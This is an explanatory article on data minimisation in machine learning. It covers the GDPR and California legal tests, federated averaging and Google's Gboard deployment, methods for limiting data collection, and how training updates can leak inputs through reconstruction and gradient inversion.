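# Data Minimisation in Machine Learning: Focused Updates, Early Aggregation and Deletion

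## The principle, and how a federated training round works

Data minimisation is the privacy law principle that an organisation may handle only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The principle is in tension with machine learning, because models tend to improve with more examples. Federated learning trains a model on data that stays where people produced it, for instance on their phones. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2016 and presented it as minimisation by design. Instead of its owner's data, each phone sends a server a list of numbers made for one training task. The server combines the lists from many phones, and the provider does not need to keep any single list afterwards.

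### The legal rule

The data minimisation principle, set out in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing covers practically any operation on such data, including collection, storage, use and erasure. The controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, must comply with the principle and be able to demonstrate that it does.

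The regulation does not define "adequate", "relevant" or "limited to what is necessary". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, applies the same wording in British law. It explains that data are adequate if they are enough to fulfil the stated purpose properly, relevant if they have a rational link to that purpose, and limited to what is necessary if the organisation holds no more than it needs for that purpose.

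Adequacy can require collecting more data. In one of the ICO's examples, a small club manages with names and email addresses, but needs more data once its membership grows and it must keep track of subscriptions. A recruitment agency collects irrelevant data if it asks applicants for office jobs about health conditions that matter only in certain manual work. Under the necessity test, an employer may record the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work, even if no accident ever happens, but has no such reason to record everyone else's. The ICO rules out collecting data "on the off-chance that it might be useful in the future". Whether data is adequate, relevant and necessary depends on the purpose, so the controller has to decide the purpose first.

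Recital 39, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. If a company could reasonably train a model without a central copy of people's messages, it is therefore harder to argue that the copy is necessary.

Article 5 also contains two related principles. Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), limits the controller to specific, explicit and legitimate purposes and bars later uses incompatible with them. Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), allows the controller to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Both make allowances for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics.

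Suppose a company collects what people type on its phone keyboard to train a model that predicts the next word. Purpose limitation governs whether the advertising department may also use the messages. Minimisation limits the company to the data it needs for training, which may not include whole messages or the names and times attached to them. Storage limitation governs when the company must erase the data.

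Section 1798.100(c) of California's Civil Code requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context in which the business obtained the information. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-01* (2024) quotes the factors that the state's regulations attach to this test: the minimum information that the purpose requires, the possible negative effects on consumers, and any safeguards against those effects, such as encryption or automatic deletion within a set period. Safeguards therefore count towards whether collection is proportionate in California, whereas Article 5 of the GDPR lists security as a separate principle, and good security does not by itself make surplus data necessary.

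### Focused collection

The designers of federated learning often use the phrase "focused collection" alongside "data minimisation". They took it from *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*, a report the Obama administration released on 23 February 2012, which called on Congress to pass a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. *White House Announces Consumer Bill of Rights*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists focused collection as the sixth of seven rights. Under it, companies should collect only as much personal data as they need for specified purposes. Once they no longer need the data, they should securely dispose of it or de-identify it, unless the law requires them to keep it.

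Focused collection could still be broad. The White House gave search engines as an example of services that may collect widely, and may log people's queries, provided that their purposes are clear and they keep personal data no longer than necessary for those purposes. It also allowed companies to find new uses for data after collecting it, if they told people and offered them a choice.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and called it "a direct application of the principle" set out in the White House report. They argued that a phone sends only the minimal update necessary to improve a particular model. The update is useful only for the current version of that model, so the server has no reason to store it after applying it.

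### Central training

The kind of model considered here is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that together determine its predictions. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the predictions fit a set of examples better. For a keyboard that predicts the next word, the examples need no human labelling, because whatever word someone types after "see you" is the right answer.

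In ordinary central training, a company collects typed text from its users' phones and stores it in a data centre. It cleans the text, for instance by removing duplicates, and then trains the model. *Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company can shuffle the examples and spread them evenly over its own machines, which makes training easier. Engineers may later want the text to retrain the model, compare a new design with an old one or trace an error, so the company has reason to keep it.

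The stored text can be highly sensitive. McMahan and colleagues point out that people type passwords, web addresses and private messages. Removing names is a weak remedy, because someone can still put people at risk by matching an "anonymised" dataset against other data.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning leaves the text on the phones and sends the model to them. The participating phones are called clients, and the provider's machines that coordinate them are called the server. Training proceeds in rounds, and the standard algorithm for a round is the one McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging.

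*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how a phone joins a round, using the example of training Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, to determine when to suggest a search query. A phone checks in with the server when it is charging and connected to Wi-Fi, typically at night. It gives the name of the device population it belongs to, but nothing that could identify the device or its user. Once a set number of phones have connected, the server gives each one a training task. It also tells each phone how long to wait before checking in again, which spreads the load and keeps individual devices from counting too much or too little.

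The phones start from the current model, whose parameters in round $t$ are $w_t$. Each phone $k$ then improves its own copy using the $n_k$ examples in its memory. It splits the examples into small batches and takes one step for each batch $b$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the batch. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so the phone changes the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. If a batch holds $B$ examples and the phone goes through its data $E$ times, it takes $E n_k / B$ local steps. With 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes, it takes 240 steps. The phone then sends its updated model, $w_{t+1}^{k}$, back to the server.

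The server takes a weighted average, in which a phone with more examples counts for more. If $S_t$ is the set of phones in the round, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all $K$ clients, which applies when every client takes part. When the server picks only some clients, the weights have to add up to one over those clients, as they do here.

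In a small example, a single parameter stands at 0.50 when the round begins. Three phones with 100, 300 and 600 examples train on their own text and arrive at 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new value is 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.33 = 0.51. The phones could instead have sent their changes (+0.10, −0.10 and +0.05), whose weighted average of +0.01 gives the same result. An update in this sense is a list of numbers showing how one client's data would change the model. A real update has one number for each parameter, often millions.

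In a simpler scheme, each phone would compute one gradient over all its data and send it, but this takes a great many rounds of training. Rounds are limited because phones are often offline and each joins only a few rounds a day. Uploads are also slow, and McMahan and colleagues expected speeds of one megabyte per second or less. Computing on an idle phone is a negligible burden by comparison. They therefore let phones take many local steps between exchanges, which cut the number of rounds in their experiments by a factor of 10 to 100.

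Averaging separately trained models does not always produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a markedly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging matches the second case, because every phone begins the round from the same shared model.

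In Google's production system, which its engineers describe in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the server writes the combined parameters and some summary metrics to storage when a round closes. The next round starts from the new average. Gboard's next-word predictor was trained on this system, and in live tests with users it outperformed a model of the same type that Google had trained on its servers. Google's researchers report a similar result for a simpler kind of language model in *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019). Later additions, described by Zhang, Ramage and colleagues in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), include secure aggregation and differential privacy. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how far one person's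 data can affect the result.

### Phones and institutions as clients

The 2016 papers were about phones and tablets. A later survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), widened the definition to any set of clients that work together on a learning problem, coordinated by a central server. Each client keeps its raw data, and the learning relies on "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation". A focused update is limited to the minimum information the learning task needs. Updates are aggregated as early as possible, expressly to minimise data. The definition leaves out peer-to-peer schemes, which have no central server.

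Data minimisation is thus part of the definition of federated learning, but as a design aim. Calling a system federated does not establish how much information its updates contain.

The survey's names for the two main settings are still in use. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other personal devices. In cross-silo federated learning, they are organisations, such as hospitals or banks. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say that the cross-silo setting usually has no more than a hundred clients, while the cross-device setting can have millions. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that cross-silo training can involve as few as two organisations, and that a device may hold less private data than an organisation and has tighter limits on computing and communication.

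The setting affects what people gain when data stay with the client. A phone mostly holds its owner's data, so the owner's messages stay with the owner. A hospital has already collected and stored the records of thousands of patients. Federated learning avoids creating a further copy of those records at another institution, but it doesn't reduce what the hospital holds.

### Four parts of minimisation

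By 2021 Google's federated learning researchers had divided data minimisation into four parts:

- Focused collection: collect only the data that the specific computation needs.
- Limited access: at every stage, let as few people as possible reach the data.
- Early aggregation: combine individual contributions as soon as possible, so that people and later processing steps see only the total.
- Minimal retention: discard both the data collected and anything computed from them as soon as possible.

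This engineer's reading of the principle is broader than Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR. Minimal retention corresponds to the GDPR's storage limitation principle, and limited access overlaps with its security principle. Article 5 does not mention aggregation, but aggregation matters in law as a means of minimising data, because a controller that needs only a total has little justification for holding the individual figures.

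A system can satisfy some of the four parts and fail others. A provider might collect narrowly focused updates and then keep them for years, or add them up immediately but let many employees watch them arrive. None of the four is unique to federated learning. A company that trains centrally can drop fields it does not need, restrict access to the dataset and delete it after training. But the central system does most of its minimising on the server, after the text has arrived, whereas the federated system turns the text into an update before anything leaves the phone.

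### Minimisation and anonymisation

The same researchers distinguish minimisation, which concerns how an organisation runs a computation and handles data along the way, from anonymisation, which concerns what the computation releases. An anonymised result should not reveal anything particular to one individual, so a trained model's parameters should be much the same whether or not any one person took part.

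Data can be minimised without being anonymised, and vice versa. Suppose a keyboard company's phones send focused updates, its server adds them up immediately, and its staff never see an individual update. If the finished model still completes the words "my card number is" with a customer's actual card number, the company has minimised the data but not anonymised it. Another company might store every message its customers ever typed but publish only the total number of messages per country, with enough random noise that no one customer makes a visible difference. The published totals are anonymous, but the company holds far more data than it needs to count messages.

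### Who might look, and where

A privacy claim about a federated system has to specify where in the system it applies and to which observer. The table traces the keyboard data from the phone to the released model.

| Place | What is there | Who might look | Principle at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Typed text | Anyone with access to the device | Minimisation |
| Network | An update on its way to the server | Eavesdroppers | Minimisation |
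| Server, before averaging | Individual updates | Administrators, intruders | Minimisation |
| Server, after averaging | Combined models and metrics | The provider's engineers and analysts | Anonymisation |
| Other phones, in later rounds | The current shared model | Owners of participating devices | Anonymisation |
| Released product | The final model | Anyone who uses it | Anonymisation |

The number of possible observers grows towards the bottom of the table. Few people should have administrator access to the coordinating server, while almost anyone may be able to get a model that ships on millions of phones.

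Without access to the phone itself, the provider could learn most about an individual from the updates on the server before they are averaged. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that clients must still place some trust in the server. Researchers distinguish two ways that trust could fail. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, but its operator tries to learn what they can from the messages it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol to extract more information about a phone's owner, for example by sending that phone a specially altered model. Protections against an honest-but-curious server may not work against a malicious one.

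## How much data a model needs

It is hard to say how much data is needed when the purpose is to make a model more accurate, because more data nearly always helps a little. The task is easier for a small club, which can go through its membership form and say which fields it uses.

Suppose that a model's error rate depends on the number of records $n$ in its training data as follows:

$$\text{error}(n) = 0.10 + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

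The 0.10 is error that the company can't remove by gathering more records of the same kind. The model is wrong 10.5% of the time with 10,000 records and 10.05% of the time with 1,000,000, so gathering the extra 990,000 records lowers its error rate by 0.45 percentage points.

Over a million predictions, that gain prevents 4,500 errors. It might justify the extra records in a model that screens for cancer, but they are harder to defend in one that suggests the next word on a keyboard. The GDPR gives no figure for either. The controller picks the purpose, the accuracy measure and the target, so it makes the first decision about what is necessary. A regulator or court may review that decision.

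### Accuracy as a legal purpose

Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, point out that many services could run without detailed personal data. A search engine can rank pages by matching words, and a film site can recommend the films that sell the most cinema tickets. Companies collect people's search and viewing histories to improve the results.

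The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, considered "improving user experience" generally too vague as a stated purpose for using personal data. Biega and Finck think better wording would often solve the problem. A video service that wrote "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely meet the duty to specify a purpose, so that duty does little by itself to limit the use of data. The necessity test is stricter. A controller probably fails it if less personal data, or anonymous data, would give the same results.

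To apply that test, someone has to decide when two sets of results count as the same. Biega and Finck suggest tying the purpose to measured performance. A search company, for example, might state that its purpose is to rank relevant pages a certain number of positions higher than it would without personal data. It would still have to choose a metric, decide how to measure it, and say whether the improvement must hold on average or for each person who supplies data. A change often counts as an improvement on one metric but not on another. Metrics are also proxies. Companies count clicks because they cannot observe satisfaction, and under this approach the click count would determine which data they may collect.

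### What a controller can reduce, and where

When assessing the amount of data, the European Data Protection Board considers the types and categories of data and their level of detail as well as the number of records, as *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) notes.

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of minimisation techniques in machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of minimisation. Its example is a hospital that trains a model to predict a disease. In horizontal minimisation, the hospital uses fewer patients' records. In vertical minimisation, it holds less information about each patient, by leaving out an attribute, recording an age range instead of an exact age, or adding random error to a value. In transformative minimisation, it converts each record into a form that people cannot readily interpret, such as a list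 of numbers computed from it. Using fewer records protects the patients whom the hospital leaves out, but not those whose records it uses.

It also matters whether minimisation happens before or after an organisation collects the data. If a patient's device converts an exact age into a range, the hospital never learns the age, whereas a patient who relies on the hospital to convert it has to trust the hospital with the full record first. Many established techniques work only after collection. For instance, methods for choosing the most useful training examples generally need all the examples to choose from, so a company may have to collect more data than it needs before it can tell which examples to keep.

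Some methods still need full records from one group of people but let later users disclose less. Staab and colleagues describe one that trains a decision tree on the first group's records. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions such as "older than 45?", and its cut-off points become the boundaries of the ranges that new users report. If the tree never distinguishes between ages 30 and 45, a new user in that range reports only the range, not an exact age.

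The framework identifies six points at which someone could get hold of data, either by running that part of the system or by breaking into it. The table applies these points to the example hospital, which sends its data to a cloud provider for training and prediction. The last column gives Staab and colleagues' assessment of federated learning without further protections.

| Point of access | What someone there could obtain | Effect of federated learning alone |
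|---|---|---|
| Collection of training data | Records as patients send them | Partial protection |
| Training data after preparation | Cleaned records on their way to the provider | No reliable protection |
| Collection of data for a prediction | A new patient's details | None: it covers only training |
| Prediction data after preparation | The new patient's cleaned details | None: it covers only training |
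| Storage | Whatever the hospital has kept | Partial protection |
| Trained model | Whatever the model reveals about its training data | No reliable protection |

Staab and colleagues classify federated learning as a transformation that clients carry out before sending anything. It mainly targets the first row, where its protection is only partial because a curious collector can extract full training examples from an update. According to the review, federated learning alone provides no formal privacy guarantee. Adding secure computation and differential privacy can provide guarantees and extend protection to the prepared training data and the trained model.

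Federated learning also does not settle how much data a model needs. A provider could train a keyboard model on ten thousand phones or ten million, and each phone's update would be equally focused. The provider would still need a reason to involve the larger number.

### Fewer ratings per person

Researchers have tested how far accuracy really depends on large amounts of personal data. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, made an early attempt with recommender systems, which predict how a person will rate films or places they have not yet rated. They defined necessity in terms of performance, in two ways. Let $k$ be the number of ratings the system keeps for each user, $L_u(k)$ the resulting loss of quality for user $u$ compared with keeping everything, and $\lambda$ the loss the controller will tolerate.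 Global minimisation looks for the smallest $k$ that keeps the average loss within the limit:

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} L_u(k) \le \lambda$$

Per-user minimisation looks for the smallest $k$ for which $L_u(k) \le \lambda$ holds for every user in the set $U$.

The researchers' main experiment used film ratings from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. They gave the system all the ratings from 70% of these people. For the other 30%, they held back some ratings for testing and gave the system only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 of each person's remaining ratings. They tried seven ways of choosing which ratings to keep, including picking them at random, taking the most recent and taking those for the user's favourite films.

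They also compared two standard algorithms. The nearest-neighbour method predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Matrix factorisation describes each person and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The table gives the typical size of the prediction error (the root-mean-square error) when the system kept a random selection. Ratings ranged from 0.5 to 5.

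| Ratings kept per person | Share withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

With matrix factorisation, withholding 90% of a person's ratings raised the error by just 0.025, but the experiment favoured this result. The algorithm had already learned from the complete ratings of the other 70% of users, so the result shows only that a system with plenty of background data needs little from each further person. Ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 also made up 61% of the total, so even a crude guess was seldom far off.

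The choice of ratings mattered as well as the number, and a larger set was not always more adequate. When matrix factorisation received only a person's favourite films, its error rose from 0.886 with one film to 0.999 with fifteen. Biega and colleagues suggest that the extra favourites gave the algorithm an increasingly skewed picture of the person's taste.

Averages also hid large losses for some individuals, so a system could satisfy the global definition but fail the per-user one. The researchers could not reliably predict which users would have large losses. For the nearest-neighbour method, characteristics such as the number of ratings and the popularity of the films explained at most about 10% of the variation in loss. To protect every user, a controller would therefore have to keep more data about everyone or find a way to measure each person's loss without first collecting all their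 ratings.

### Stopping when the curve flattens

A controller that is still collecting data cannot test how its model would perform with data it does not yet have. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by using the data already collected to predict the effect of collecting more. A learning curve, or performance curve, shows how a model's performance changes with the amount of training data. Norway's data protection authority had suggested examining such curves in 2018 guidance.

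As training data accumulates, a model's performance typically goes through three phases. At first the model performs poorly because it has too little data, then it improves steadily, and finally more data brings almost no improvement. Shanmugam and colleagues argue that collecting personal data in the final phase is hard to justify as necessary.

Their method, which they call FIDO, works in a loop:

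1. The controller collects a small batch of data.
2. It trains the model on samples of increasing size from everything collected so far, and measures the error of each version on a separate validation set.
3. It fits a curve to the results and estimates the slope at the current amount of data, meaning how much one more record would reduce the error.
4. If the slope is shallower than a threshold $t$, collection stops. Otherwise the controller collects another batch.

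The fitted curve has three pieces, one per phase, each of the form $f(x) = a x^{-b}$. Earlier work usually fitted a single curve of this form, which extends the steady improvement of the middle phase into the flat phase and so overestimates the value of further data.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested FIDO on ratings of films and local businesses. In one test with 1,500 users who had rated businesses, the correct stopping point, calculated using all the data, was 42% of the data. FIDO stopped at 41%, and the commonly used single curve stopped at 62%. A controller that relied on the single curve would have collected about 50% more data than its own rule allowed.

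The answer still depends on the threshold $t$, which the controller sets. In the example with error $0.10 + 0.5/\sqrt{n}$, one more record reduces the error by about $0.25\,n^{-3/2}$, which is $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ at 10,000 records and $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ at 1,000,000. A company that sets $t$ to the first value stops at 10,000 records and one that sets it to the second stops at 1,000,000, though both apply the rule correctly.

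The correct stopping point was similarly sensitive to the threshold on real data. In a version of the business test that requested the most uncertain ratings first, it was 22% of the data at a threshold of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, 42% at $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and 75% at $1 \times 10^{-7}$. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest setting the threshold according to users' preferences, or low enough that stopping does not affect their experience. A regulator could check either standard, though neither follows from the text of the GDPR.

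They also acknowledge that a controller acting in bad faith could choose a kind of model that needs a lot of personal data. The curve would accurately show that need, so a regulator would have to ask whether a model that needs less data could do the job. The method also treats all records as equally sensitive, which is reasonable for film ratings but not for a mixture of postcodes and diagnoses.

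### Choosing which entries to keep

Learning curves concern how many records to collect. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) considers which entries to keep within each record. The selection can differ from person to person, because an applicant's medical history might matter for one loan decision and be irrelevant to another.

They set this up as an optimisation problem. The data is a table $X$ with one row for each of $n$ people and one column for each of $p$ attributes, together with the correct answers $Y$. A second table $B$, of the same shape as $X$, has a 1 for every entry the controller keeps and the symbol $\perp$ for every entry it removes. The problem is then

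$$\min_{B}\ \lVert B \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\hat{\theta}; X, Y) - J(\theta^{*}; X, Y) \le \alpha$$

$$\text{where} \quad \hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i \odot B_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The controller should keep as few entries as possible, provided that a model trained on what remains is almost as good as one trained on everything. $\lVert B \rVert_1$ counts the entries kept. The parameters $\theta^{*}$ come from training on the full table, and $\hat{\theta}$ from training on the reduced one. $x_i \odot B_i$ is person $i$'s record after the removals. $J$ is the average loss of each model on the full data, and $\alpha$ is the largest drop in quality that the controller will accept.

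Solving this exactly is impractical because every candidate $B$ requires training another model. Ganesh and colleagues tried several approximations, and an evolutionary search worked best on banking data. It starts from random selections, repeatedly alters and combines them, and keeps those that produce the best models.

The banking dataset covered 11,162 customers whom a bank had contacted in a telemarketing campaign, and the researchers minimised a training set of about a quarter of them. Most of the data was unnecessary for this purpose, since keeping 18.75% of the entries reduced accuracy by 2% and keeping 6.25% reduced it by 5%.

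It is less clear which entries were superfluous. Ganesh and colleagues ran the search five times with different random starting points, keeping a quarter of the entries each time. The selections from any two runs overlapped by at most 25.51%. Many quite different selections were therefore good enough, so a controller could not easily justify any one entry by saying the model needed it.

Ganesh and colleagues also assume that someone has already gathered a complete table of data, as with a census that analysts later use for many tasks. Their method can limit what a controller retains or passes on, but the people in the table have already provided their full records.

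### Smaller datasets and privacy

People usually expect minimisation to reduce the harm from a data breach. Ganesh and colleagues tested this by simulating two attacks on the reduced data.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to fill in the missing entries. If a bank deletes a customer's age but keeps the entry "retired", anyone can make a fair guess at the age. The simulated attacker made such guesses using averages and correlations from a separate half of the dataset, which stood in for public information. The researchers scored how close the guesses came to the true values. The risk remained significant even at the highest levels of minimisation, both for the bank customers and for a second dataset of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, where the attacker could still reconstruct much of a digit with half of its pixels missing.

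In a re-identification attack, the attacker already has information about a person and tries to find that person's row in the reduced table. The attacker ranks the rows by how likely they are to match, and the score is one divided by the position of the correct row, averaged over everyone. A correct row scores 1 in first place and 0.25 in fourth. For the digits, the score stayed close to 1 under most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. For the bank data, the risk followed the size of the dataset more closely.

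This was a demanding test because the attacker held each person's complete original record. Someone who knew only a few facts about a customer would do worse. Biega and colleagues had found a similar problem when they calculated how few ratings would single out a person among the users in their data. When they cut each profile to three randomly chosen ratings, the right two of those three were enough on average. Short profiles revealed less about each person than full ones, but they were still distinctive.

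How the controller reduces the data makes a large difference. When Ganesh and colleagues deleted whole records at random, both risks fell roughly in line with the size of the dataset, because people whose records had been deleted could no longer be found in it. Deleting the least useful attributes from every record preserved accuracy reasonably well but did little to prevent re-identification, because the remaining attributes could still identify people.

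They proposed adding privacy to the selection itself. Each entry gets a score

$$C_{ij} = B_{ij} + \beta V_{ij}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is now 1 if the original method would keep the entry and 0 if it would not, $V_{ij}$ is a privacy score for the attribute, and $\beta$ sets how much privacy counts. The controller removes the entries with the lowest totals. To hinder re-identification, an attribute scores lower the more distinct values it has, so a phone number goes before a gender. To hinder reconstruction, it scores lower the more closely it correlates with other attributes.

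On the digits, setting $\beta$ to 1.5 cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy, though the improvement against reconstruction was smaller. The bank data showed similar benefits, but a census dataset about employment did not, which Ganesh and colleagues attribute to the choice of $\beta$. A controller would therefore have to test the adjustment on its own data before relying on it.

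*Only What's Necessary* (Aslam, Ray and colleagues, 2026) measured privacy directly in a different setting, software that detects unusual events in surveillance video. The researchers reduced the video in various ways and trained two models on each version, one to detect anomalies and one to recognise private attributes such as skin tone, gender and visible faces. The table shows some of their results. A detection score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect. The two leakage columns are standard measures of how well the second model recognised private attributes, so lower is better.

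| Version of the video | Detection (CUHK Avenue footage) | Leakage, mean average precision (%) | Leakage, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0 | 70.2 | 0.396 |
| Every tenth frame | 73.4 | 68.2 | 0.321 |
| People blurred | 75.6 | 62.4 | 0.211 |
| People masked out | 68.4 | 59.1 | 0.198 |
| Background removed | 50.6 | 68.2 | 0.259 |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.9 | 61.4 | 0.201 |

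Using every tenth frame lowered detection by almost ten points and barely changed the first measure of leakage, because a face is as recognisable in one frame as in ten. Blurring people lowered detection less and protected them better. Removing the background harmed detection most, because the software could no longer find anomalies, and it left the people in view. Aslam and colleagues preferred combining fewer frames with blurring, although on this footage the combination differed little from blurring alone.

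Leakage of private attributes had to be measured on a separate collection of 515 videos, because the surveillance datasets have no labels for those attributes. The scores therefore show how well each technique hides the attributes in that collection rather than in the surveillance footage, and a stronger recognition model might extract more.

Shrinking a dataset reduces some risks but can increase others. Staab and colleagues point out that if a company trains for the same length of time on fewer examples, the model processes each one more often and is more likely to memorise it. Differential privacy requires more data to reach a given accuracy, so a controller that uses it to reduce privacy risk may need to collect more.

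### The objection from small groups

Average accuracy can also hide effects on minorities. Biega and colleagues consider it plausible that minimisation harms marginalised groups, because a recommender needs only a few ratings from someone whose tastes many others share, but needs more from someone in a minority to give recommendations of the same quality. Their evidence is indirect, because they found that losses varied widely between individuals but did not test for differences between demographic groups.

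For example, suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 training records come from a majority group and 100 from a minority, that the model learns about each group only from that group's records, and that the earlier error formula applies to each. The error is 10.5% for the majority and 15% for the minority, but the average is only about 10.55%. Another 900 majority records would lower the majority's error by about 0.02 percentage points. Another 900 minority records would lower the minority's error by 3.4 points, but the average by less than 0.04. A controller that looked only at the average might stop collecting in either case.

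Selecting data by its usefulness can expose some people more than others. Ganesh and colleagues warn that minimisation tends to remove records that resemble the majority, since those are the most redundant, and so leaves minorities more exposed. Shanmugam and colleagues found that methods which request the most informative ratings first took a large share of them from a small number of users, which is partly why they recommend random selection. They also found that more data does not help everyone, even within a group. About a fifth of users received worse predictions as the system collected more data.

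Biega and Finck note that a company has difficulty checking whether its model works equally well for everyone if it does not record sensitive attributes such as ethnicity or gender.

These objections apply to cutting data indiscriminately, which the legal principle does not require. Biega and Finck argue that adequacy can oblige a controller to process more data where a group is underrepresented, because the GDPR also requires fairness and accuracy. In the example, the controller could collect all 900 extra records from the minority. Members of the minority would then get a better model, but a larger share of them would have had to hand over their data.

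## What a device sends instead of its data

A federated system's claim to minimise data depends on how little its updates reveal, however many people take part. If the provider could work out someone's messages from the update their phone sent, keeping the messages on the phone would do little to protect that person's privacy.

### The 2016 argument

The designers of federated learning intended an update to contain only the minimum needed to improve one version of one model. Konečný and colleagues argued in 2016 that this makes an update much less useful for other purposes than the original data. They added that an update cannot contain more information than the data used to compute it, and they expected it to generally contain much less.

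They also pointed out that an update has one number for each parameter, so its size doesn't depend on how much data the phone holds. It would be far smaller than a large collection of videos, for example. They argued that keeping a central copy of the data gives intruders two places to attack, the phone and the cloud, whereas federated learning leaves only the phone.

They wrote that updates "may still contain private information", depending on the model and the algorithm. To protect against a malicious server, they suggested local differential privacy, in which each phone adds random noise to its own update before sending it.

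Two of the four, McMahan and Ramage, later described the risk more bluntly in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), written with other Google researchers. They wrote that a dishonest or compromised provider could analyse individual updates from the first generation of federated systems and infer private details about participants.

### The data processing inequality

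The claim that an update cannot contain more information than the data rests on a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be the data on a phone, $U$ the update, and $S$ any fact about the phone's owner, such as whether they are ill. The phone computes $U$ from $X$ and the current model $w$, which the server already has. Then

$$I(S; U \mid w) \le I(S; X \mid w)$$

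The mutual information $I$ measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here for someone who already knows the model. The server therefore cannot learn more about the owner's health from the update than from the messages.

The theorem sets only an upper limit on the information in an update and doesn't establish how far below that limit the update falls. It holds for any processing, so a phone that sent its messages spelled backwards would satisfy it, even though the reversed messages contain as much information as the originals. To show that an update contains much less information than the data, the designers would need a separate argument about the particular calculation.

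Comparing sizes can show that an update doesn't contain all of a phone's video, but it can't show this for text. At four bytes per number, an update for a model with a million parameters takes about 4 MB. If the phone holds 4 GB of video, the update is a thousandth of that size and cannot hold it all. But a day's typing may take only 3 KB, or about 500 words, so the same update is more than a thousand times larger than the text.

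In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) make a similar comparison for single images. If a model has fewer parameters than the image has pixels, anyone trying to reconstruct the image has to fill in missing information. They expect parameters to outnumber pixels in most computer vision applications.

### Recovering an input by division

An update with room for the data need not contain it, but in one common type of network layer the calculation copies the input into the update almost directly. Each unit, or neuron, in a fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias:

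$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Let $\delta$ be the neuron's error, meaning how fast the loss changes as $z$ changes. The gradients for the weights and the bias are then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta x \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the error, and the bias gradient is the error alone. A phone sends both, so anyone who receives them can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the input. If the input is (0.2, 0.7) and the error is 0.5, the phone sends (0.10, 0.35) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and the recipient computes (0.10, 0.35)/0.5 = (0.2, 0.7). Geiping and colleagues proved that this kind of calculation recovers a single input exactly from the gradient of any network of fully connected layers with a bias, unless the errors are all zero.

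Now suppose the phone averages the gradients of two examples, the second with input (0.9, 0.1) and error −0.3. The second example's weight gradient is (−0.27, −0.03). The averages are (−0.085, 0.16) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias, and dividing the first by the second gives (−0.85, 1.6). This is 2.5 times the first input minus 1.5 times the second. It matches neither input, and if the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, it is not a possible image.

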